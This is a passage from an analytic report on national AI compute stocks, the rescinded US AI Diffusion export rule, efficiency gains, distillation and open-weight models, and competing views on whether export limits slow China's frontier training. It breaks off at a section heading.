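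It would also have none left for experiments, and research takes 3.4 to 9.4 times as much chip time as final runs. Over a year, 50,000 chips supply 438 million chip-hours. If research takes its usual share, 42 to 100 million hours remain for final runs, enough for 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to five runs the size of K3's. Tech Buzz China estimates that a whole K3-scale effort takes 25,000 to 50,000 H100e for much of a year, so 50,000 chips would support only one or two developers like Moonshot. That estimate assumes mostly Chinese hardware, so a developer using H100s might need slightly fewer.

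If the country used its 50,000 chips only for serving and kept them busy around the clock, they could process about 1 trillion tokens a day at Corvino's rate or 21 trillion at DeepSeek's early-2025 rate. China's reported 500 trillion tokens a day come to about 360,000 per person. The 50,000 chips could supply that much to fewer than 3 million people at Corvino's rate, or to 60 million, roughly the population of Italy, at DeepSeek's. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would need about 1.2 million chips to supply the same amount per person, even at DeepSeek's rate.

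A country could also split the stock. Half might support one developer of about Moonshot's size while the other half served 0.5 to 11 trillion tokens a day. Even the whole stock could not support a developer that kept pace with OpenAI, whose R&D fleet alone was about 17 times as large at the end of 2025.

### Announced chips and working chips

National totals often combine chips that are running with chips that have only been announced. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* sorts each owner's Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced, as of 1 October 2026. In July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.07 million chips in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell line, which pairs Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Just under 5% were deployed, and roughly 80% were only announced. By October the index counted 550,000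 deployed at Colossus 2 alone, based on a post by Elon Musk, but the national programmes' counts had changed much less.

The table converts the larger clusters into H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 and each GH200 (an H100 packaged with an Nvidia processor) as 1.

| Place | Operating | Installing or announced | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 11,000 | 62,000 announced | Start-ups |
| South Korea | 37,000 | Up to 650,000 announced, including some already operating | Large companies, national model teams |
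| European Union | 92,000 | 36,000 installing, 1 to 1.25 million planned | Researchers, industry, Microsoft |
| United Arab Emirates | None listed | 87,500 installing | OpenAI |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,800 | Up to 1.5 million announced | A university now, the state firm HUMAIN later |

These are minimum figures, because the index covers only disclosed Nvidia clusters. It leaves out many small providers, and the big American cloud companies don't say how many chips they keep in each country.

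### India shares its chips among start-ups

India's government subsidises chip time that private operators rent out, mostly to start-ups and researchers. The largest Indian operator in the index, Yotta, has 8,192 working H100s, and E2E Networks has 1,024 B200s. Together they have about 10,800 H100e. Split equally among a hundred start-ups, that would be about 108 each. This is plenty for adapting an existing model, but only about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3's final run would have needed to finish in 100 days.

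In practice, the sharing is far from equal. Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, rents 4,096 H100s from Yotta, half of Yotta's working fleet. Those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the estimated training compute for Meituan's LongCat 2.0. A second tenant of that size would leave very little of the pool for anyone else.

Larger orders have been slow to arrive. Yotta aimed to open a cluster of 20,736 B300s near Delhi in August 2026, but on 1 October the index still listed it as announced. An earlier order for 8,192 B200s and 2,048 H200s appears in a share registration that Yotta's parent company withdrew in January 2026, and nobody has confirmed that the chips were installed. The conglomerate Reliance Industries has the biggest plan, a one-gigawatt site that it is building in Gujarat. Epoch AI guessed from the power figure that the site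 could hold 450,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100e. That is close to what India would need to match China's token use per person, but the site's chip type and schedule are uncertain.

### South Korea backs companies and a contest

South Korea's figure of 260,000 chips combines the plans of the government and several companies. According to the index, the science ministry's share is "up to 50,000", starting with 13,000. The rest would go to Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver, most of which make things other than AI models. The total also includes server graphics cards with less computing power than the main Blackwell chips, so 650,000 H100e is an upper limit.

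The government has bought at least 8,160 of the B200s now running. NHN Cloud operates 6,120 of them, and the internet company Kakao operates 2,040. Naver and SK Telecom together run about 5,000 more, and NHN has about 1,500 for its own use.

The ministry has also been running a contest in which several teams build competing national models and some drop out at each round. If one team had all 8,160 government B200s for 100 days, it could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two and a half times the estimate for K3. Five teams sharing them would get about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, half the K3 estimate, but the country would have five groups of people who had trained a large model. Some Korean teams now work at a smaller scale. The start-up Upstage, for example, rents about 500 B200s from SK Telecom, which in 100 days could provide roughly as much computing power as DeepSeek used for V3.

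Britain has made the opposite choice with an even smaller stock. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a consortium of British firms is building one open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Even using all 5,448 of the machine's GH200s for 100 days, the consortium could do only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Europe shares public machines and plans bigger ones

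The EU's working public stock consists of supercomputers built for science. The largest is JUPITER in Germany, with 23,536 GH200s. With Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, Jean Zay in France and Arrhenius in Sweden, the total is about 36,000 H100e. JUPITER alone could do a K3-scale run in about five weeks, but climate scientists, physicists and many others also want time on it.

European companies have a similar amount. Deutsche Telekom runs up to 10,000 B200s in Munich for industrial customers. Mistral, the French developer, is installing 13,800 GB300s south of Paris, enough for a fairly serious model programme of its own. The index listed this cluster as live in July but moved it back to "installing" in October, because nobody had confirmed that the site was operating after its target date at the end of June. This is one of Europe's best-known clusters, so the totals for less visible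 ones are somewhat doubtful too.

A third group of chips is in Europe but serves an American company. At Sines in Portugal, the British firm Nscale operates more than 12,600 GB300s (about 31,500 H100e) for Microsoft. Portuguese firms may be able to buy AI services that run on these chips, but they can't decide to train a model on them.

The planned gigafactories would be much bigger. Woodward and Rogoyski describe four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each, run by European-led consortia as part of a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion. If the chips match today's Blackwells, each site would have 250,000 H100e, about what one frontier developer needed for R&D in 2024 or 2025. Five sites would hold 500,000 chips, slightly fewer than Musk says Colossus 2 already has. The consortia have to import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity.

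A gigafactory could therefore give Europe a serious developer, or several developers of Moonshot's size, but the leaders will have advanced by the time it opens. The consortium that runs it will decide whether to use it to train one model or to rent time on it to hundreds of firms. A consortium that has to recover its costs may prefer customers who serve models, because they pay every month.

### The Gulf hosts foreign models

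The Gulf states have chosen much larger sites and foreign partners. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus that American companies will help operate, and Epoch AI lists it at five gigawatts. OpenAI will use a one-gigawatt part of it called Stargate UAE. The first 35,000 GB300s (87,500 H100e) were still being installed on 1 October. Epoch once estimated from the planned power and date that the completed campus would have around 20 million H100e in 2030, but it called this estimate very rough.

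The Emirates also have a national developer, whose Falcon models are open-weight. But most of the computing at Stargate UAE will presumably run OpenAI's models, so one of the world's largest AI sites could be in a country that trains only modest models of its own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the government accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return.

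HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi company, plans to build data centres and Arabic-language models, and has announced plans for up to 600,000 GB300s, starting with 18,000. The index doesn't show how many chips HUMAIN has in operation, and the only operating Saudi cluster it lists is a university's, with 2,800 GH200s. If HUMAIN received all 600,000 GB300s, it would have 1.5 million H100e, nearly as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. To use them for its own models, it would need customers and researchers on a similar scale to OpenAI's, so it is more likely to rent them to foreign developers.

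### The American attempt to set national stocks

A US rule that existed for a few months in 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most of these countries could import. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including South Korea, Japan, Britain, Germany and France, could buy without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. All other countries, including Switzerland, India and the Gulf states, had a cap.

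The cap used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million between 2025 and 2027:

790 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Several allowances sat on top of this, and the larger ones did not count towards the cap.

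| Buyer | Limit | Counted towards the country's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyers | About 1,700 H100e a year per company | No |
| Other firms without trusted status | About 50,000 H100e per country | Yes |
| The same firms, if their government signed an agreement with the US | About 100,000 H100e per country | Yes |
| Trusted firms from the middle group | Up to 320,000 H100e by 2027 | No |
| Trusted cloud companies from allied countries | 7% of their worldwide computing power in any one country | No |

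BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that trusted firms had separate allocations, so a country's stock could have exceeded its own cap. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a 7% allocation would have let it put 350,000 in a single middle-group country, seven times that country's cap. The rule left much more room for foreign-owned chips in a country than for chips that local firms controlled.

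That was intentional. In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and to keep frontier training at home. It considered 50,000 chips enough for foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses. It also hoped to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis, describes a further aim of keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule put the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP.

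The cap didn't quite achieve that. A country that put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in about 67 days. It would have had to persuade the firms that owned the chips to cooperate and stop nearly all other work on them, at great cost to the rest of the economy.

Harithas also argues that the cap would have shrunk as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The ratings this report uses for other countries give about 20,000 of either. Fewer chips would do the same work, but the country would fall behind others. A stock of 50,000 H100e was a sixth of the largest data centre in June 2025 and about 4% of the largest in November 2026. The largest sites were doubling every seven months, so a cap fixed for three years would have suited the industry poorly.

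### Rhodium's criticism and the rule's end

Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) of Rhodium Group, an American research firm, made a similar complaint in *Silent Saboteurs* a few weeks after the rule appeared. They called the design highly interventionist and warned that its caps and ratios defied market logic in some cases and could soon become obsolete. They also objected that the rule split the EU's single market by putting Poland, Austria and the Baltic states in the middle group but not Germany and France. A gigafactory with 250,000 H100e would have faced no limit in Germany, but in Poland it would have been five times the national cap, which would have applied unless the operator won trusted status.

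Goujon and colleagues also expected diplomatic trouble, since governments increasingly see access to computing as a right. Harithas explains the grievance by distinguishing between telling a country that it was never going to win and forbidding it to try. Defenders of the rule replied that it mostly preserved existing conditions, because more than half of the world's AI computing was already in the United States and few middle-group countries had large projects under way.

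That defence was reasonable in early 2025, but later orders soon made it outdated. Yotta's planned cluster near Delhi would use 51,840 H100e, slightly more than India's entire allowance, and the first chips for Stargate UAE come to 87,500. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had predicted that India would reach its cap quickly, although it described 50,000 as enough for much of the commercial use in most countries. Yotta and G42 could have applied for trusted status, but four American government departments would have reviewed each application. The rule would therefore have given Washington a say in almost every large project outside its circle of allies, which the paper describes as a source of bargaining power.

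On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration said it would rescind it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), a law firm's summary, reported that BIS would not enforce the rule while it worked on a replacement. By August 2026 there was still no successor, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The older controls remain and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, cover arms-embargoed countries and groups of countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates therefore still need American licences, while India, Poland and Switzerland face no national cap.

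### Combining national stocks

Small countries could make up for their small stocks by pooling chips. Harithas suggested in 2025 that some middle-group countries might form a bloc and build AI systems good enough for their own needs, without trying to catch the United States. The case for this became stronger in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could offer its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The more widely used one returned on 1 July. A country that served these models from its own data centres would have lost access to them even though it still had the chips.

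The operating clusters in India, South Korea, the EU and Saudi Arabia total about 110,000 H100e, excluding the chips that serve Microsoft at Sines. That is less than a single frontier developer needed for R&D in 2024 or 2025. If every announced chip arrived, these countries and the United Arab Emirates would together have 3.4 to 3.7 million H100e, close to China's frontier-usable stock today. Most of those chips won't arrive before the late 2020s, if they arrive at all.

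Adding up the totals also overstates what countries could train together, because clusters in Delhi, Seoul and Munich are too far apart to share a large training run. Countries that want a joint frontier model have to buy new chips together and agree on where to put them. Agreeing on a location is hard even within the EU, which plans to split 500,000 chips among four or five gigafactories instead of building one site about as large as Colossus 2.

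Countries that share a data centre have to divide its computing time. If the EU split one gigafactory equally among its 27 countries, each would have continuous use of about 9,300 H100e, less than India has now. Equal shares would suit universities and small firms, but training a leading model would take most of the gigafactory for months, and the other 26 governments would have to accept that one country's developer was using it.

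The United States also has a say, because nearly all the chips in these plans are American designs. Under the Diffusion Framework, a trusted firm from the middle group would have needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Without the Framework, the terms vary by country, and a pool whose members have different ties to China might have to accept the strictest conditions Washington sets for any of them.

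Governments have managed something comparable before. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built because the United States, though an ally, could in principle deny it access to GPS. However, a satellite system serves every member at once, while an hour of chip time goes to only one of them. The nearest recent example in AI is a supercomputer in India that the Emirates financed in 2026, which involves only two countries and still uses chips from the United States.

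## Do better methods and open models make up for missing chips?

Developers keep finding ways to train and run equally good models with less computing. A country short of chips could therefore wait until the ability it wants requires no more computing than it has. Whether that is a good plan depends on how fast the requirement falls and on what better-equipped countries do in the meantime.

### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

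Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of pre-training performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a much faster fall. It groups models into bands by benchmark score and tracks how the computing needed to reach each band changes over time. Replies to the post estimated a 16- to 26-fold drop a year for three of the bands and objected that the method overstates progress, but they also called threefold too low.

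The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure covers only pre-training, while the higher figures also include post-training and distillation, which is training on the outputs of a stronger model. The higher figures include these because they measure how little compute a later developer needs to match a score that someone else has already reached.

The final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier, yet K3 scores clearly higher on Artificial Analysis's index. This suggests that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell at least 20-fold in a year. But the K3 estimate is rough, and Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computing for its level.

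The table applies these rates to a country with 50,000 H100s that wants to match Grok 4 a year after its release. The figures are based on 35% utilisation and exclude compute used for research.

| Fall in one year | Computing needed | Days on 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 334 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 111 |
| 16-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 |
| 60-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 |

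Some of the savings come from mixture-of-experts models such as Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which Tech Buzz China estimates would have needed 33 times as much computing to train if all its parameters had been active. Nobody would have trained it that way, so the real saving is smaller.

Serving models is also taking less chip time. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash, its smaller model, keeping the size and design of April's version but adding post-training. DeepSeek says the update substantially outperforms April's preview of the larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. A chip can process about 3.5 times as many tokens with Flash as with Pro, so the chip time needed for that level of ability fell about 3.5-fold in three months. These are DeepSeek's own results, and three months at one company are a poor guide to the yearly rate.

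Other methods reduce the memory a model needs to generate text. A model uses a stored record of the earlier text to produce each new token. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses this record, and its sparse attention uses only part of it. MiniMax and Alibaba have tried linear attention, which condenses the record into a summary of fixed size. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, argues that scarce chips probably pushed Chinese developers towards such methods. It also notes that closed models are hard to compare because their designs are secret. American developers may have found similar savings without publishing them.

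### Why a gain for everyone leaves the gap alone

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of such gains on competition. An access effect lets more actors train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect lets each actor train a better model with the chips it already has. The actors with the most chips therefore tend to reach new abilities first, even as older abilities spread.

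Suppose one country has 16 units of training compute, another has 1, and a new method makes everyone's chips three times as productive. The countries now have the equivalent of 48 units and 3, so the ratio is still 16 to 1. The smaller country can now train a model with an ability that took 2 units under the old method, which only the larger country could do before. The larger country can now reach an ability that would have taken 20 units, which neither country could do before.

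How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute (chips multiplied by how productively they are used) halves the errors on some task. If the larger country's model is wrong 1% of the time, the smaller country's is wrong 2.3% of the time. After the threefold gain in both countries, the rates are 0.7% and 1.7%. A bank that accepts any error rate below 2% could then use either model. The gap still matters where models compete directly, as when one side looks for flaws in software that the other is defending.

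A gain that only the smaller country received would narrow the gap from 16-fold to about fivefold. Followers pick up leaders' methods quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways this happens, including gossip, researchers changing jobs, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed it was possible.

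American developers also use Chinese methods. According to Hugging Face, Meta's researchers built on a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had published, and an OpenAI research lead credited it with greatly speeding up such work at most American laboratories. Chinese developers publish much of what they learn, so much of their efficiency advantage soon reaches firms with far more chips.

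The gap would also shrink if additional compute stopped improving models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), written after several large pre-training runs had reportedly disappointed their makers, argued that many more companies would probably produce frontier models if bigger pre-training runs no longer drove progress. OpenAI did use a smaller final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but its chip stock grew 4.5-fold that year. Pre-training became somewhat less important, but leading developers found other uses for their chips.

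DeepSeek doesn't seem to expect good methods to replace chips. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng told investors in leaked comments that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model. That is more than 12 times DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei and equals about 100,000 H100e, roughly 50 times the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

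### Do cheaper tokens free chips?

If each token takes *e* times less chip time and people use *n* times as many tokens, the chips needed change by a factor of *n* ÷ *e*. Efficiency gains therefore free chips only if token use grows more slowly than efficiency. A tax office that answers 10 million questions a year needs a third as many chips after a threefold gain, because the number of questions doesn't depend on the price of a token. Most demand, however, has grown as token prices fell.

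Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek set off a price war in 2024 by cutting its prices to a thirtieth of OpenAI's, and that it cut them again by more than half in 2025. But China's token use grew so quickly that prices were rising again by 2026, which suggests that efficiency gains had not left chips idle.

The newest open models aren't especially cheap either. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

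Anthropic's accounts suggest that leading firms use the chips they save for more training, research and internal work. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, so it spent about a sixth as much on serving per dollar of sales. Higher prices or a different mix of customers may explain part of this drop. Anthropic's total use of chips didn't fall, and its spending on training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold.

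### What distillation saves

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to searching for good answers. Distillation skips this search, most of which the stronger model's developer has already done.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that such data is an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, especially when developers add it before pre-training ends. But he thinks distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and he strongly disagrees that progress would stop or slow substantially without it.

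The amounts of data are large but much smaller than those used in pre-training. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers charity, relays a claim by Anthropic that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months. If each exchange contained 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 0.15 to 1.5 trillion tokens, or 0.4% to 4% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to train LongCat.

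This fits the view of Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He says defences against distillation will affect post-training for smaller releases between flagship models, and he expects restrictions on rented chips to have a major effect on the flagships' large pre-training runs.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 with data it obtained illicitly from American laboratories. Moonshot has attributed the gains to changes in the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in the gains of each generation of American models they distil. Anthropic and OpenAI have described distillation attempts that they say they disrupted, but both compete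 with the firms they accuse. Their accounts are better evidence that developers try to distil their models than of how much distillation improves the results.

Distillation doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to serve a model of a given size, because each token takes the same amount of computation whether the model learned from a rival's answers or from its own attempts. Alibaba could distil every new version of Claude and still need as many chips as before to answer the same number of requests. Distillation saves chips in serving only when it makes a small model good enough to replace a larger one.

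### Testing the thirteen-month estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank behind one of the estimates of China's chip stock, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese companies. According to 80,000 Hours, IFP's researchers estimate that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the actual lag is six and a half months. They credit distillation with closing roughly half the gap, an effect equivalent to having four times as many chips. ServerNews reports the same lag. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a market commentary and a weak source on technical matters, adds that IFP derived the 13 months from its estimate of a 16-fold American lead in training compute, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

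All of these accounts are second-hand, but a simple model gives nearly the same numbers. If the effective compute behind the leading models grows by a factor *g* each year, a follower with *R* times less of it trails by

lag in months = 12 × ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If better methods contribute another factor of 3 a year, effective computing grows 12.6-fold a year (*g* = 12.6), and a 16-fold disadvantage means a lag of 13.1 months. A 6.5-month lag corresponds to a fourfold disadvantage, so distillation would have to make up the remaining factor of four.

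The share credited to distillation exactly equals 13 minus 6.5. If IFP calculated it by this subtraction, it also includes everything else that helps followers, such as published methods, researchers who change jobs and training aimed at popular benchmarks. It would also include any error in the 16-fold ratio.

That ratio is open to question. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenario), argues that AI capability depends on how much compute a single project has, and that both countries divide their compute among many companies. The table applies the formula to three possible ratios.

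| Comparison | Ratio | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in the United States and China (Epoch AI's shares) | 7 | 9 months |
| Training compute in the two countries (IFP) | 16 | 13 months |
| Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 and DeepSeek's in mid-2026 | 60 | 19 months |

The lowest ratio leaves less than three months of the lag to be explained by distillation and all other factors, while the highest leaves more than a year. The lag also depends on how fast frontier methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, a 16-fold ratio gives a lag of only ten months.

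The observed lag isn't fixed either. scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is the first kind. It changes abruptly whenever either side releases a strong model, and even a 13-month lag would be within the range that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

ChinaTalk estimates that the new American rule on rented chips adds six months to the American lead. By the formula above, losing all the rented chips, a third of China's frontier-usable compute, would set China back only about two months. ChinaTalk may have allowed for the growth that the rule prevents, but the difference shows how uncertain it is to convert chips into months.

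Forecasts of what would happen without distillation vary just as much. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that China's lag could widen to about nine months, from between three and six. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and evasion of chip controls, though Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

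A better test may come soon, since Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had strengthened its defences against distillation. But the rule on rented chips took effect the following month, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either change could be responsible. Chan's distinction suggests that weaker updates to existing models would point to the stronger defences, and delayed flagships to a shortage of chips.

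### Who supplies the chips for an open model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a country that could not have trained the model can still use it, but whoever runs it has to supply the chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s before any working data. Its final training run probably took about 8,000 H100s for 100 days. CFR points out that K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop, but a university or a medium-sized company could afford 35 chips.

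Serving a whole population takes many more chips. If a country of 10 million people used as many tokens per person as China reports, it would need 3.6 trillion tokens a day. Tech Buzz China cites a benchmark in which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s handled about 79 billion tokens a day, under conditions that favoured Nvidia. At that rate, the country would need about 46 racks, or 3,300 chips. That is about 8,200 H100e, slightly less than India has running now.

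Open weights also give local developers a cheaper starting point. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the post-training that turned V3 into R1, its first widely known reasoning model. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 150,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3's training took. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A firm with a few hundred chips can adapt a good model to its own language or industry, even though it could never have paid for the pre-training.

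Publishing its models lets a country reach foreign users without supplying all the chips. Tech Buzz China estimated in mid-2026 that the OpenRouter service sent about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models. Serving those tokens would take roughly 1,000 to 5,700 of DeepSeek's Huawei chips, depending on which models people used. Other companies host the same models, so some of that work runs on their chips.

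A developer that releases an open model gives up revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download. The income that goes to other hosts can't pay for the developer's next training run. The developer also learns much less about how people use the model, and it can't recall copies if it later finds a fault.

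Developers that want paying customers still have to run their own service. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users. Those chips equal at least 20,000 H100e, and in a year they would supply about nine times as many chip-hours as K3's final training run probably took.

The host pays for the chips and electricity, and it depends on the developer for the next version. If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, a host without a large training cluster could keep adapting the last open one but couldn't build its successor. The host also depends on chip suppliers, and CFR notes that American companies make almost all the chips that can run K3. Huawei's chips are a partial alternative, since a Chinese cloud company was running R1 on them within weeks of the model's release. But unlike the customers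 who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the host keeps a working copy that no foreign government can switch off.

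## Do export limits hold back frontier training or the wider industry?

Countries with few chips can still get methods and open models, but a government can stop chips at a border. The United States has been trying to stop them from reaching China since October 2022, yet Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. People who take the limits seriously explain this in two ways. One explanation is that a chip shortage was never likely to prevent a single good model, but harms the industry as a whole. The other is that China can still gather enough chips for one laboratory, and that the limits will matter only when it can't.

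### Heim's production lines

Lennart Heim made the first case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary published a few months after DeepSeek's R1 startled US policymakers. He compares AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it will struggle to make several at once or supply a large market. Its unit costs will also be higher than those of a competitor with ten factories, which can spread its fixed costs over far more goods.

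Heim put the American share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%. China's share is plenty for one priority project, since American companies used only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models. The shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many people they can serve. It also leaves China with fewer AI services and chips to sell abroad.

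The argument needs a second step, which is that breadth matters more than having the best model. Heim asks readers to picture AI systems as remote colleagues whom nobody has met. The number that an economy can employ depends on its chips, so a country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, and the gains compound. (His own shares imply a ratio of about six.)

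He did expect the limits to affect individual models eventually. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and be much harder to run as one machine. These disadvantages grow with the size of the training run.

Heim also thought China would probably match American models during 2025, but it didn't on Epoch AI's index. If scarce chips are part of the reason, the limits have held back China's best models somewhat as well as its wider industry, which is a larger effect than he claimed.

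### Harithas and the single laboratory

Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the decisive factor is whether China can put enough chips in one place for at least one of its laboratories to match the American leaders. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but he thinks comparing these totals is misleading. He draws an analogy to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough warheads to deter and gains little from having as many as its rival.

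By that standard he thought China was doing well. It had enough chips to match xAI's run on about 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. The state could help by pooling computing power, as it had tried to do through a national network since 2022. It could also hide a large cluster's electricity use behind an aluminium smelter or a hydroelectric dam, and Harithas warned that the United States might learn of a Chinese advance one or two years late.

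He expects this to stop working. If training runs keep growing, a single frontier model will need millions of GPUs by 2030, and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips won't supply that many. On this view, export limits are meant to raise the minimum needed to compete until improvised strategies fail.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives some historical support. In its first export rules, the United States underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips and relied too heavily on limiting the speed of the connections between them.

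Still, Harithas counts chips without adjusting for speed, which overstates China's position. His 4.6 million consists of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, 790,000 A800s and H800s, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. At the ratings used elsewhere for Chinese stocks, these equal between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100e, depending on the mix of models. Different types of chip also can't easily be combined to train one model, so the largest possible run depends on how many chips of one type a single developer controls.

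### What would count against each view

Heim assumes that advantage comes from using AI widely, while Harithas assumes that it comes from reaching the most powerful system first. Harithas describes that system as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He reports that some strategists believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century.

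Heim's position would be weaker if countries with few chips used AI as widely as countries with many, or if a single leading model gave its owner a decisive edge before it was widely deployed. China's hundreds of millions of users and its many developers are some evidence for the first possibility. But most of the traffic goes to small models, DeepSeek rations its free service, and most developers have research budgets that are tiny by Californian standards. These details fit Heim's account, so the user and developer totals are weaker evidence against it than they first appear.

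The best candidate for the second is AI research. A model that sped up research enough could widen its owner's lead faster than rivals could respond. Even then, the total stock of chips would matter, because the model's experiments would need chips too.

Harithas's view would be weakened if China gathered as many chips as the leaders and its best laboratory still fell behind, or if a country held the best model for a long time and gained little from it. Nobody can test the first possibility yet, because China's chips are still spread over many sites and firms.

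Concentrating chips for frontier training would use more of them than the number of GPUs per training run implies, because research takes most of a developer's chips. Giving one laboratory a research fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would use about a quarter of China's frontier-usable stock. The other eight developers would then have to share the rest with everybody who wants to use AI. Harithas is probably right that China could concentrate its chips this way, but Heim's production lines explain why Beijing might hesitate.

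### If the model is a weapon

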